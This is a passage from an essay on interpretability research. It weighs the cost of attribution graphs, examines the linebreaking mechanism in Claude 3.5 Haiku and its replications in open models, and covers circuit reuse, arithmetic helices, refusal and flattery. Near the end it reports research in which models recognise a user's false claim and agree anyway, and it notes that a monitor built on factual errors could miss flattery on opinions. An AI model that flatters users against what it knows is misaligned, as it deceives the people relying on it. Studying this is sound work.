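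Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, write that fully annotating a graph can take one to two researcher-hours, a job their program does for less than a dollar. They cite Lindsey and colleagues for the time estimate, but getting a clear overall picture takes less work than annotating everything. For example, in the 15 human-annotated graphs they used for comparison, people had grouped an average of about 34 features. With the pruning used for that comparison, a graph has roughly 585 features, so the annotators had grouped about 6% of them.

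The three figures are not independent, since two come from Anthropic's work with the method and the third cites that work. Lindsey and colleagues present their estimate as an impression from practice and describe no timed experiment. It is probably a fair guide to how quickly an expert can get the gist of a good graph, but not to how long a newcomer would need.

Lindsey and colleagues' graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of their prompts, though they say this share is difficult to quantify precisely. The rate can vary with the behavior. In their study of rhyming poems, they found features for planned words in about half of the poems. They could not tell whether the model had not planned the others or their dictionary had missed the features.

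These estimates allow a rough calculation of what a useful graph costs. Let $p$ be the share of prompts that give insight, $t_s$ the hours spent on a success and $t_f$ the hours spent on a failure. The expected time for each useful graph is

$$H=t_s+\frac{1-p}{p}\,t_f.$$

With $p=1/4$, there are three failures for every success. If each failure takes as long as a success, 1 to 2 hours, then a useful graph takes 4 to 8 hours in total. If researchers can recognize a failure after 15 minutes, the total falls to between 1.75 and 2.75 hours. If they spend twice as long on a failure as on a success, it rises to between 7 and 14 hours. Lindsey and colleagues do not report how long the failures took, so any of these estimates could be closest.

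The calculation also assumes that any prompt on which the method works will do. That is reasonable for someone looking for interesting mechanisms, who can drop a prompt that fails and try another. But someone who needs to explain one particular answer, such as a harmful reply to a customer, can't substitute another prompt if the method fails on that one.

### From one graph to a mechanism

Even a useful graph traces only one output. In their 2025 review *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from several organizations note that researchers often find general algorithms only by studying many related prompts and working out what they have in common.

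The review gives an example from the company Goodfire, which studied how the small model GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Some features in the graph were active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11, so someone who read only that graph would learn little about how the model handles a starting year like 1745.

The time it takes to explain a mechanism seems to depend less on the number of prompts than on how many separate steps someone has to understand and how hard each one is. Twenty useful graphs at 4 to 8 hours each would take 80 to 160 hours, but twenty graphs of wrapped text would not have revealed the rotation in the boundary heads, which the researchers found in the weights of a head. They also didn't need to read a graph for every line width, because they could measure the features on synthetic text at all 28 widths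 at once.

It therefore helps to separate the costs by how often researchers have to pay them.

| How often researchers pay | What it covered for linebreaking | Published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Once per model | Training the dictionary | Computer time for two other models |
| Once for many models | Graph software and its interface | None for staff time |
| For each prompt | Computing, pruning, labeling and grouping a graph | 1 to 2 hours of reading when the method works |
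| For each behavior | The failed first attempt, synthetic text, geometry, analysis of heads, validation | None |

Ameisen and colleagues estimate the computer time needed to train dictionaries on two of Google's open Gemma 2 models. A dictionary of 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter model would take about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100, an AI processor. A dictionary of 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,844 hours, or two and a half days on 64 H100s. These figures only suggest the scale for the linebreaking study, because it used a different kind of dictionary with 10 million features, and Gurnee and colleagues do not report its training time. The figures also leave out the engineers' time. The graph method paper has 27 authors, and the acknowledgments in its companion paper credit several other Anthropic teams for systems the work relied on.

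Other researchers no longer have to do all of this work themselves. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues list free software for computing graphs, dictionaries already trained for some small open models, and a website, Neuronpedia, that computes graphs so users don't need their own hardware. By the time of their review, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs there. These shared tools have made graphs much easier to produce, but someone still has to read them. At 1 to 2 hours each, reading 7,000 graphs would take 7,000 to 14,000 hours, or about three and a half to seven years of full-time work for one person.

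The largest unknown is how much researcher time it takes to explain each behavior. Gurnee and colleagues do not say how many months or person-months the study took, or how much of their working time each of the seven authors spent on it. In the acknowledgments, they also thank colleagues who discussed the ringing, advised on the framing and improved the figures, along with the team that built the graph software.

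In their history of earlier studies, Ameisen and colleagues give no duration to compare it with. They describe early work on circuits as largely manual, requiring specific hypotheses and purpose-built methods to check them. Conmy and colleagues later automated part of the search with a program that repeatedly patches components to find the ones a task depends on. Patching requires a new run of the model at each step, so other researchers developed a faster approximation. These methods identify the components that matter and the connections between them, but not what each component does. Such a search would probably have found the boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but someone would still have had to work out that they rotate the count.

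## Whether the explanation holds in other models

Researchers studying a different model could skip most of this work if that model used the same method as Claude 3.5 Haiku to break lines, but they would have to start again if each model had its own method.

Within Claude 3.5 Haiku, the explanation is quite general. The boundary heads work at any line width, and Gurnee and colleagues say in a footnote that they also work for other separators, such as double newlines or vertical bars. A head's QK part handles the position and its OV part separately copies the kind of separator, so if every line ended in a vertical bar, the same head could detect the approaching end of the line and pass on the bar. They give no accuracy figures for these other separators.

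The count features are also similar in dictionaries of different sizes. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this is because counting has to begin at the start of the line, which gives the features a fixed point from which to spread out. But all these dictionaries describe the same network, so their agreement is no evidence about other models.

### Which open models can wrap text

In February 2026, Viacheslav Sinii and Nikita Balagansky of T-Tech repeated part of the study on models whose weights anyone can download. They wrapped 1,000 documents from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, at 150 characters per line. Each document originally had no newlines and was long enough to fill at least ten lines. Some tokenizers merge a newline with spaces or other characters, so they counted any token containing a newline as a newline.

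They then measured how often each model's top prediction was a newline at the places where the text wrapped.

| Models | Newline accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, from Small to XL | 12.3% to 19.7% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 39.0% |
| Qwen3, 1.7B and larger | 60.7% to 67.8% |
| Gemma-3 | 63.9% to 75.1% |
| Gemma-2 | 71.1% to 78.1% |

The probabilities show the same gap. At the wrap points, the GPT-2 models gave newlines an average probability of 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.39 for Pythia-410m, 0.55 for Qwen3-8B and 0.58 for Gemma-2-9B.

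Even a model that counts perfectly would not score 100%, because it also has to predict the next word. If 8 characters remain on the line and the next word is "aluminum", the text wraps, but a model that predicts "tin" could reasonably not predict a newline, because "tin" would fit. The test is also hard because its line width is the longest that Gurnee and colleagues tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and wrapped text is usually narrower.

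More seriously, T-Tech scored the models only where a newline was correct, so a model that predicted a newline after every word would get a perfect score. The stronger models are unlikely to do that, but the percentages don't measure how often they break a line too early.

The most surprising result is that GPT-2-XL, with about 1.5 billion parameters, scored 19.7%, while Pythia-410m, with about a quarter as many, scored 63.8%. T-Tech attributes the gap mainly to training data, which is plausible. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from web pages, which usually has few newlines within a paragraph because the browser wraps the lines. Pythia's training data, the Pile, includes source code, court opinions and emails, where fixed-width lines are common.

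However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the two families also have different tokenizers and represent token positions differently. Either difference could affect how well a model learns to count characters. A cleaner test would train the same model design on both data collections. Model size clearly matters too, since accuracy rose by almost 28 percentage points between Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, which were trained on the same data.

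### The count in open models

T-Tech next trained a linear probe at each layer of seven models to predict the number of characters since the last newline. They also averaged the best layer's activations for each character count and applied principal component analysis to the averages, as Gurnee and colleagues had done.

| Model | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variation captured by three components |
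|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

In the models with high probe scores, the averages lie in order along a smooth curve, much as they do in Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-2's curve is less regular. The similarity across models is good evidence that a curved representation of the count is common, especially since the models come from several companies and learned from different data.

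But the probe scores don't explain the differences in accuracy very well. Pythia-410m predicts newlines far better than Pythia-160m, but its probe score is slightly lower. Gemma-3-4B has a much lower probe score than either, although every Gemma-3 model that T-Tech tested got at least 63.9% of the newlines right. This may be because a linear probe uses a single direction, so it can fit a strongly curved representation poorly even when all the information is there. Counting is also only one step in predicting a newline. Pythia-410m may be better at inferring the line width or at judging whether the next word fits, neither of which T-Tech studied.

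Using only one width also means that a probe can't distinguish the character count from the characters remaining. When every line has a limit of 150, the characters remaining are always $r=150-c$, where $c$ is the character count. If a probe predicts the count as $\hat c$, then $150-\hat c$ predicts the characters remaining with errors of the same size, so the $R^2$ is identical. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the two quantities separately, and its representation of the characters remaining appears only after boundary heads have compared the count with the width. With several widths, as in the original study, a count of 42 goes with 8 characters remaining in some texts and 58 in others.

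This makes the difference in layers hard to interpret. T-Tech notes that the best layer was not among the first two in any model, whereas in Claude 3.5 Haiku a probe already did very well after layer 1. The open models may need more layers to count. But their best layers could also be ones that contain both the count and the characters remaining, which would help a probe that doesn't distinguish them. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the count in Claude 3.5 Haiku kept getting sharper over the next few layers, so the original result doesn't show that it is clearest after layer 1.

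The curves in the open models also seem simpler, with three components capturing about as much of the variation as six do in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Extra dimensions let a model distinguish nearby counts more sharply, so these models may count less precisely. The single line width may again contribute, because if all the lines end at the same place, a few large changes near the end could account for much of the variation.

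*Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (Sinii, 2026), an apparently unfinished draft, contains no finding that contradicts the original study. It introduces its results as "contrary to the demonstration of Anthropic", but the sentence continues only with the placeholders "lala1", "lala2" and "lala3". The draft is dated 16 January 2026 and has one set of plots, for Llama-3.1-8B. It shares an author, a subject and a model with the post that T-Tech published five weeks later, so it is almost certainly an early version of the same project.

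### The period of the curve

T-Tech also measured how quickly the curve turns. In the plane of the first two components, they calculated the angle $\theta(p)$ of each count $p$ around the center and fitted a straight line:

$$\theta(p)=\omega p+b,\qquad T=\frac{2\pi}{|\omega|}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of characters needed for a full turn. It was 154.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 154.2 for Qwen3-8B and 155.1 for Gemma-2-9B, all close to the wrapping width of 150. For GPT-2 it was 177.1, and the fit was poorer.

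It is tempting to conclude that these models adapt the curve so that one line of text makes one turn. But T-Tech fitted the angle only to counts below 150, and the length of that range can produce a similar number by itself. Principal components of a smooth sequence often look like slow waves. Suppose the first is half a wave and the second a full wave of the same size:

$$x(p)=\cos\left(\frac{\pi p}{150}\right),\qquad y(p)=\cos\left(\frac{2\pi p}{150}\right).$$

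These points form an arch with two separate ends, and nothing in it repeats. Even so, the angle changes by 270° from one end to the other, and fitting a straight line to the angle gives a period of about 170 characters. With a range of 80 characters instead of 150, the same arch would give a period of about 90. A period near 150 is therefore weak evidence of any adaptation to the line width, although the arch isn't a full explanation, because the stronger models' curves turn somewhat faster. Dyer and Kording (2023) warn more generally in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* that when neuroscientists use this kind of analysis, patterns that look simple and intuitive can mislead.

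Todd and colleagues got almost the same period for Llama-3.1-8B, 154.77 characters, but they also fitted it to counts up to 150, so their result doesn't settle the matter. Their data for longer lines are more informative. An ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variation they measured at counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when they extended the range to 300. A counter with a true period of 155 should make a second turn over the longer range, but the curve did not do so in the three dimensions they examined. They had chosen those dimensions using the shorter range, so a second turn could exist in other dimensions. Repeating the fit on text wrapped at 80 and 120 characters would be a simple test of whether the period follows the width.

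T-Tech also reports that the curve turns counterclockwise in Llama and Qwen and clockwise in Gemma-2 and GPT-2. This difference is meaningless because the sign of each principal component is arbitrary, and flipping one sign reverses the direction in which the curve turns.

### Features with the wrong labels

T-Tech looked for character-count features in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-2, using published sparse dictionaries instead of training new ones. It averaged each feature's activation at every character count and picked the features whose averages varied most. One feature in Llama peaks at about 62 characters and one in Gemma at about 69. In all three models, the peaks of the top 20 features cover almost the whole line, as they do in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

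T-Tech then compared these measurements with automatic labels, the descriptions that a language model writes after reading texts that activate a feature. The labels often sounded plausible but left out the feature's role in tracking position, so someone who searched them for a feature that counts characters could easily conclude that the model has none. People also had trouble recognizing this role in the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku. T-Tech does not say what share of the labels were wrong.

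The selected features also seem to capture the open models' curves well. When T-Tech kept only the part of each average that lies along the directions of these features, the Llama and Gemma curves hardly changed. This test is more lenient than the original, in which Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the curve using the actual strengths of the ten features. T-Tech's method allows any combination of the features' directions, including combinations that never occur in the model.

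### Removing the count from Llama-3.1-8B

T-Tech acknowledges that its probes show only a correlation. The best causal evidence comes from Todd and colleagues, who also studied Llama-3.1-8B before fine-tuning it. Their behavioral test is also stricter, since it counts newlines in the wrong places. They wrapped 300 documents at widths from 1 to 300 characters and recorded the first place on each line where the model predicted a newline. For example, suppose the width is 50 characters and the model breaks a line after 30, when the next word has 6. The word would have brought the line to only 36, so the model misses by 14.

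Llama's average error of 13.5 characters makes its counting look worse than it usually is, because a minority of very early breaks, 40 to more than 100 characters too soon, raises the average. Only about a third of the first newlines came too early, and most of those were close to the right place. The model also needs examples. When it had seen only one to three earlier lines, its average error was 32.9 characters. The average can't be compared directly with Claude 3.5 Haiku's results, because the widths go up to twice the longest one tested on that model. At a width of 150, Llama's error was 7.6 characters.

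Todd and colleagues found a helix-like curve at layer 5, where their probe also worked best, with 96.8% of the curve's variation in three directions. Removing those directions raised the error at width 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions had almost no effect. These results agree with the ablation in Claude 3.5 Haiku and are good evidence that Llama uses something in these directions to place newlines.

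It is less clear whether the model uses the helix itself. An idealized helix can be built from three probes, two for the turning part and one for the steadily increasing count. Removing the directions of those probes had little effect at widths up to 150. The model apparently doesn't need the probe directions as long as the main directions of variation remain. The main directions may also carry other information that changes along the line, such as the number of characters remaining.

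There are two other reasons for caution. Random directions usually contain much less of a model's activity than its main directions do, so removing them is a weak comparison. A stricter one would remove directions that vary as much as the ablated ones but have nothing to do with counting. Also, Todd and colleagues report the ablation's effect only on linebreaking, while Gurnee and colleagues also showed that predictions other than newlines hardly changed. Nobody seems to have repeated the original study's most precise test, patching one count with another.

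### Boundary heads and counting heads

There is much less evidence for the attention heads that do the computation. Neither T-Tech nor Todd and colleagues looked for boundary heads in the models they studied.

The closest result comes from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model related to the one above. Dunefsky and colleagues gave it prompts containing several random strings of equal length, such as three of 30 characters. To predict where the third string ends, the model can compare the current position with the length of the earlier strings, much as it would compare the character count with the line width. The researchers found that it stores this length at the delimiter that closes each string, as Claude 3.5 Haiku stores the line width at the newline. When they replaced the activations at the first two delimiters with activations from a prompt with shorter strings, the model usually predicted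 that the third string would end near the shorter length.

Three heads in layer 18 compare the current position with the earlier length. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the vectors the heads use for each. In two of the heads, the vector for each position best matched the vector for an equal length, and in the third the match was slightly offset. The two sets of vectors lay on similar curves, and their similarities showed the same ringing as in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

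This makes it more likely that other models have boundary heads, but it isn't a replication on wrapped text. The analysis starts with vectors that have already passed through the QK part of the heads, so it doesn't show whether the heads rotate one curve to align it with the other or receive them already aligned. Two of its three authors also worked on the original study, which helped them know what to look for but makes the result less independent than T-Tech's.

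Attention heads may not work this way in every model. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, found that heads in Qwen3-4B reshape the representation of code indentation much more than heads in two Gemma-2 models do.

No published work appears to test whether early heads in another model add up token lengths as they do in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The later peaks in the open models could mean that these models spread the counting over more layers or count differently. The following table compares the steps of the original explanation with the closest evidence from other models.

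| Step in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Closest evidence elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Predicts newlines in wrapped text | Several model families, from T-Tech and Todd and colleagues |
| Represents the count on a curve | Several model families, from the same two studies |
| Uses the directions that carry the count | Ablation in Llama-3.1-8B, from Todd and colleagues |
| Stores the line width at newlines | Lengths stored at string delimiters, from Dunefsky and colleagues |
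| Compares count and width in boundary heads | Similar heads for repeated strings, from Dunefsky and colleagues |
| Adds up token lengths in early heads | None found |
| Checks whether the next word fits | None found |

Gurnee and colleagues shared attribution graphs of a linebreaking prompt for two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B. They published the graphs without an analysis, as a starting point for others.

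### What a replication has to repeat

Finding the count in a new model seems to take much less work than finding it the first time, because T-Tech knew from the start which quantity to look for and what form it might take. A script could wrap the text, label every token, train a probe at each layer and plot the averages, and it could run on the next model with few changes. The two authors have published their code, so another team wouldn't have to write it.

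T-Tech does not report how many hours the project took. The draft and the finished post are dated five weeks apart, but that is a poor measure of working time because the project began before the draft and the authors may have had other work. The steps they could skip are a better indication of how much work they saved. Their post describes no attribution graphs, new dictionaries or analysis of individual heads.

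These savings in effort apply mainly to the representation of the count. To test the rest of the explanation, a team would still have to find the relevant heads in each model and examine their weights. They would know to look for heads that, near the end of a line, attend to earlier newlines, and they could automatically pass probes for count and width through every head's QK matrices. The search needs text wrapped at several widths, because text wrapped at a single width provides only one line width to compare with the count.

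## What carries over to other behaviors

Even a full set of replications would explain only linebreaking. The linebreaking study could still help someone who wants to know why a model flatters a user or refuses a request, but how much depends on what carries over. It would save the most work if the components carry over, because the same attention heads would contribute to the new behavior and the researcher would already know what they do. If only the pattern carries over, the heads are different, but the model again stores a quantity on a curve and compares values by rotating the curve. The study would save the least work if only the method carries over, because the researcher would have to find both the heads and the pattern from scratch, using graphs, synthetic text, probes and patching.

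### The same heads in other tasks

Some of the heads that count characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku also attend to "@@" in git diffs. The "@@" marks where a count should start, as a newline does, so the heads do nearly the same job in both cases. The boundary heads that work with vertical bars as well as newlines are a similar case. These are small extensions of the original behavior, and Gurnee and colleagues do not report how many unrelated tasks use the same heads.

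Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether an explanation carries over between less similar tasks. They were responding to a common criticism of this kind of research, that if a model handles every task in its own way, explaining each task separately leaves researchers no better off than having the whole model. They compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the first, a sentence mentions Matthew and Robert, then breaks off after "Robert gave a ring to", and the model should predict "Matthew". In the second, the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the color of the pencil.

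Both tasks require the model to pick one of several items in the text, and it does this in much the same way. Some heads detect that a word, such as "Robert" or "pencil", has occurred twice. Other heads use this signal to control which word the final heads attend to and copy. They steer the final heads away from "Robert" in the name task and toward "blue" in the color task. Of the 32 distinct heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) belonged to both.

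GPT-2 Medium named the right color only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three colors. The heads that steer away from the wrong name were active in the color task too, but they spread their signal over all the colors. When the researchers adjusted four heads to act more as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. This is good evidence that the heads can do the same job in both tasks, because the researchers used what they knew about one to improve performance on the other. But they had picked two tasks they expected to be similar. They note that in GPT-2 Small, the name circuit shares essentially no heads with the circuit for completing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

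More recent work suggests that overlap alone can be misleading. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used automated methods to find the attention heads and MLP layers that mattered most for six tasks in five open models. With one method, the circuits for two different tasks shared on average 56% of their combined components. However, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Many of the shared components, especially whole MLP layers, are apparently necessary for almost any task.

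Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, so MLP layers do not inflate their 78%. But in one Llama model, Li and Subramani found that the few attention heads shared by all the circuits also had general-purpose roles. A second automated method gave a larger difference of 5.4 points, and its circuits overlapped with the first method's by only 23% on the same task. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

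Studying single neurons instead of whole components gave almost the opposite result. Removing a task's neurons damaged mainly that task, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example. A familiar attention head in a new circuit therefore suggests what the head might do there, but a researcher still has to test whether its function is the same.

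### Curves for colors, dates and years

Curves like the one for the character count exist for many other quantities. Gurnee and colleagues found them in Claude 3.5 Haiku for the row and column numbers of Markdown tables, with the same ringing. They report no causal tests of these curves, so this finding shows only that the shape recurs.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, studied colors and dates in an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a whole text into a single vector for purposes such as search. They also studied the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 Small, using activations filtered through a sparse dictionary. The colors formed a loop in the order of the color wheel, the dates formed a loop through the calendar, and the years lay along a winding curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation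 above 0.99.

The years were not evenly spaced, however. Distances along the curve fitted a logarithmic scale much better:

$$z=\log(2019-\text{year}),$$

where 2019 is the year OpenAI released GPT-2. On this scale, 1900 and 1910 are about 0.09 apart, while 1989 and 1999 are about 0.41 apart, so the later decade takes up more than four times as much of the curve. The distances had a correlation of 0.99 with this scale. But Modell and colleagues adopted it only after an even scale had failed, which makes the close fit less convincing than a successful prediction would have been.

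All of this is evidence that the shapes are similar, but the researchers did not test whether the computation is too. They did not move a year along its curve to see whether the model's output changed, or look for attention heads that rotate one curve to match another. Karkada and colleagues' account of months and years suggests that such curves can result from the statistics of language. If so, a model could form one even if no later step used it to compare values.

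### Adding numbers on a helix

There is much better evidence that models use the curves they form for numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found that the representation of a number $a$ was close to a linear combination of

$$a,\qquad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\qquad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100.$$

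The researchers call this shape a generalized helix. It combines a straight line with four circles, on which the numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps.

On each circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles. For example, to add 27 and 36 on the circle with period 10, we add 252° and 216°. The total is 468°, which is the same direction as 108°. That is the position of 3, the last digit of 63. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 97.2° and 129.6°, which add up to 226.8°, the position of 63.

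This resembles what the boundary heads do in linebreaking, but it takes more machinery. A boundary head rotates every count by the same amount, so one fixed matrix is enough, and its attention score then compares the result with the line width. In addition, the amount of rotation depends on the second number, and the result has to be a new point on the helix. In GPT-J, attention heads mainly bring the two numbers together, and MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that these layers use an identity such as

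$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

but they could not isolate that step.

They tested the helix by running GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number, then patching in the fitted helix for the right one. They scored the patch by how much it raised the model's output for the correct answer. For comparison, they also patched in the full original activation and, separately, only the nine directions along which the activations varied most.

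| Problem | Full activation | Nine main directions | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 |
| $a-23$ | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a\times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 |
| Remainder of $a$ divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| Solve $x-a=0$ | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 |

The helix preserved more of what the model needed for addition and subtraction than the nine main directions did, but less for division, multiplication and the equation. It therefore seems to describe well what GPT-J uses to add, but the model's representation of the same numbers also contains something that other tasks require. The addition computation broadly resembles the one in linebreaking, because both work with angles on curves, but the mechanisms are different.

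### Months that form a circle and a sum that ignores it

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It doesn't rotate August halfway around a circle to February, although months seem even better suited to rotation because their representations form a circle with a period of 12.

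They showed this by swapping activations between different kinds of prompts at layer 18. When they inserted the activations for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they inserted the activations for the question about August into an addition prompt, it tended to output 14. This second kind of swap gave the expected sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The most informative cases are sums such as 3 and 15, which led to different numbers after the swap even though both correspond to March and would be the same point on a circle of 12 months.

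The circle of months does exist in the model at the word "August". But at the last token of the question, where the model works out the answer, the researchers could not reliably find the circle until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already combined the two inputs. A researcher who had seen only the circle would probably have guessed the wrong computation. The same caution applies to the open-model replications of linebreaking, which found the count curve without examining the heads that might rotate it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rotation is visible in the weights of the boundary heads, so the original claim does not depend on the curve's shape alone.

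The months do provide a strong case of shared components. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in its MLP, that help compute sums for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. These neurons write to circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, like those Kantamneni and Tegmark found. Removing them reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. This is more convincing than an overlap percentage because the neurons respond in similar ways across the tasks and the researchers could swap results between tasks.

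But the model also has to convert the sum to a month, and Feucht and colleagues did not study how it does this. It gets some questions wrong, such as which month is 20 months after October, even though its activations often contain the correct sum of 30.

Todd and colleagues also found that the number circles alone did not explain good performance on months. On a harder set of questions, with up to 95 months to add, Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.3%. Training a copy of the model solely to make its number circles more regular raised accuracy to 73.3%. When they transferred just the improved circles to the original model, it scored 37.3%. As with the count curve in linebreaking, the training helped mostly through changes outside the circles it targeted.

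### How far the method carries over

Feucht and colleagues worked in a different order from the linebreaking researchers, first using causal tests to find where the model kept each quantity and then studying the geometry there. But their project had many of the same advantages. A script could generate all 288 questions, one for each combination of 12 months and 24 offsets, with the correct answers. The search also required the researchers to state in advance how the answer should change when they swapped one quantity for another.

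These conditions are hard to meet for most behaviors. Modell and colleagues call their manual approach "clearly not scalable" and say it needs a reasonable starting hypothesis about the quantity, which could be difficult for something like emotions. Characters come in equal steps, and people agree on how to count them. A researcher studying emotions would first have to decide whether to order the texts by intensity, pleasantness or something else, and the model might use none of these.

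Sparse dictionaries and attribution graphs don't require such a choice, because the dictionary learns its features without labels. They are therefore the part of the method most likely to work on an unfamiliar behavior. A behavior that depends mostly on meaning would probably resemble the step that identifies element 13 as aluminum. The linebreaking study relied on features alone for that step, so its most striking results are of little use for explaining such a behavior.

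### Why linebreaking is a favorable case

Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying behaviors that a model performs consistently well, because such behaviors probably have crisper mechanisms. They also suggest choosing tasks that come up naturally in training and, ideally, are easy to label. Linebreaking meets all these conditions, and most of the quantities it depends on are whole numbers that a script can compute.

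Some evidence suggests that models have clearer mechanisms for tasks they perform well. In the color task, GPT-2 Medium was often wrong, and some of the heads that could have helped sent a noisy signal. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) reports a related pattern in 13 models, which did much better on arithmetic in digits than in English words. The more a model's circuit for English problems overlapped with its circuit for digits, the more English problems it tended to solve (correlation 0.75). The overlap was small, averaging 0.145, and the correlation does not show that sharing a circuit improves performance.

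Choosing favorable tasks is a sensible way to make progress, but it creates a selection effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of a model's behaviors are as favorable as linebreaking. Suppose also that researchers can find a clear mechanism for 80% of these and for 20% of the rest. Across all behaviors, the success rate is

$$0.2\times 0.8+0.8\times 0.2=0.32.$$

Suppose researchers succeed in explaining 80% of favorable behaviors but only 20% of the rest. Those who studied only favorable behaviors could easily expect the same 80% elsewhere. Nobody knows the real rates, and one successful case isn't enough to estimate them.

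Researchers found the other curves through a similar selection. People already arrange colors, dates, years, numbers and months along a line or around a circle, so researchers knew what order to look for. Their results show that models often represent familiar scales as curves, but are weak evidence of how often models do so for quantities that people have no name for.

The success rate may be lower for other behaviors because their mechanisms are messier, or because they are just as orderly but harder to see. The newline features in Claude 3.5 Haiku all looked alike until the researchers sorted them by character count. If the researchers had been unable to count characters, they might have concluded that the model had dozens of vague features and no clear mechanism. Vague features in another behavior are therefore weak evidence that its mechanism is messy. The difference matters because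 better tools could reveal a hidden pattern but couldn't simplify a complicated mechanism.

### What flattery and refusal lack

Refusal has no obvious counterpart to the character count. Whether a model refuses a request might depend on how dangerous the answer would be, how likely the user is to misuse it, or how closely the wording resembles requests the model learned to refuse in training. None of these has an agreed unit, and the model may combine several. Earlier research, cited in the Pandey study discussed below, found that a single direction in the activations mediates refusal. Researchers can use this direction to influence refusals, but it doesn't by itself explain why a model refuses one request but not a similar one.

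Labels also take more work to produce, because a person or another model has to judge whether each request is harmful, and the judges may disagree. For a borderline question about drug doses, a careful answer and a refusal could both be reasonable. If the model refuses, a researcher can't always tell whether the refusal came from an error in the computation or from a different weighting of the risks.

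Flattery is easier to study when the user says something false about a question with a known answer, because the model's responses are easy to label. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used trivia questions in which the user proposes a wrong answer and a flattering model agrees. In twelve open models, 40% to 87% of the attention heads that mattered most in this setting were also among the most important for telling true statements from false ones. Unrelated tasks also shared some of these heads, but far fewer.

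Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging statements hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the model detects the error and agrees anyway. The Gemma result supports this, but a similar result for Qwen3-8B is much weaker evidence because that model's accuracy was 50% both before and after. Guessing would give the same score if half the statements were true, so the model may have been guessing even with the heads on. In the largest models, with about 70 billion parameters, switching off the heads did not reliably change the behavior, possibly because other heads could serve the same function.

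Even for the smaller models, the study is less detailed than the account of linebreaking. It identifies heads, some of the connections between them and a direction they write to, but it doesn't explain how the heads compute that a statement is false.

Pandey also tested agreement with opinions on contested questions, which have no factual answer. Five models used many of the same heads on these prompts, but the heads wrote in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors. A monitor built on the factual signal could therefore miss a model that praises a bad poem or endorses whatever political view the user holds. Researchers would also find it harder to measure how often the monitor failed without correct answers to check it against.

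## Automating the reading of attribution graphs

Tracing a graph by hand takes 1 to 2 hours, so doing this for thousands of refusals or flattering answers is impractical. Several teams have therefore tried to automate labeling features and grouping them into supernodes.

Three programs for grouping features differ mainly in how they decide that two features belong together. One compares written descriptions of the features, another compares the words that influence each feature and the outputs it promotes, and the third compares how features respond to a set of test prompts. All three teams tried their programs on the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

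### Grouping features by description

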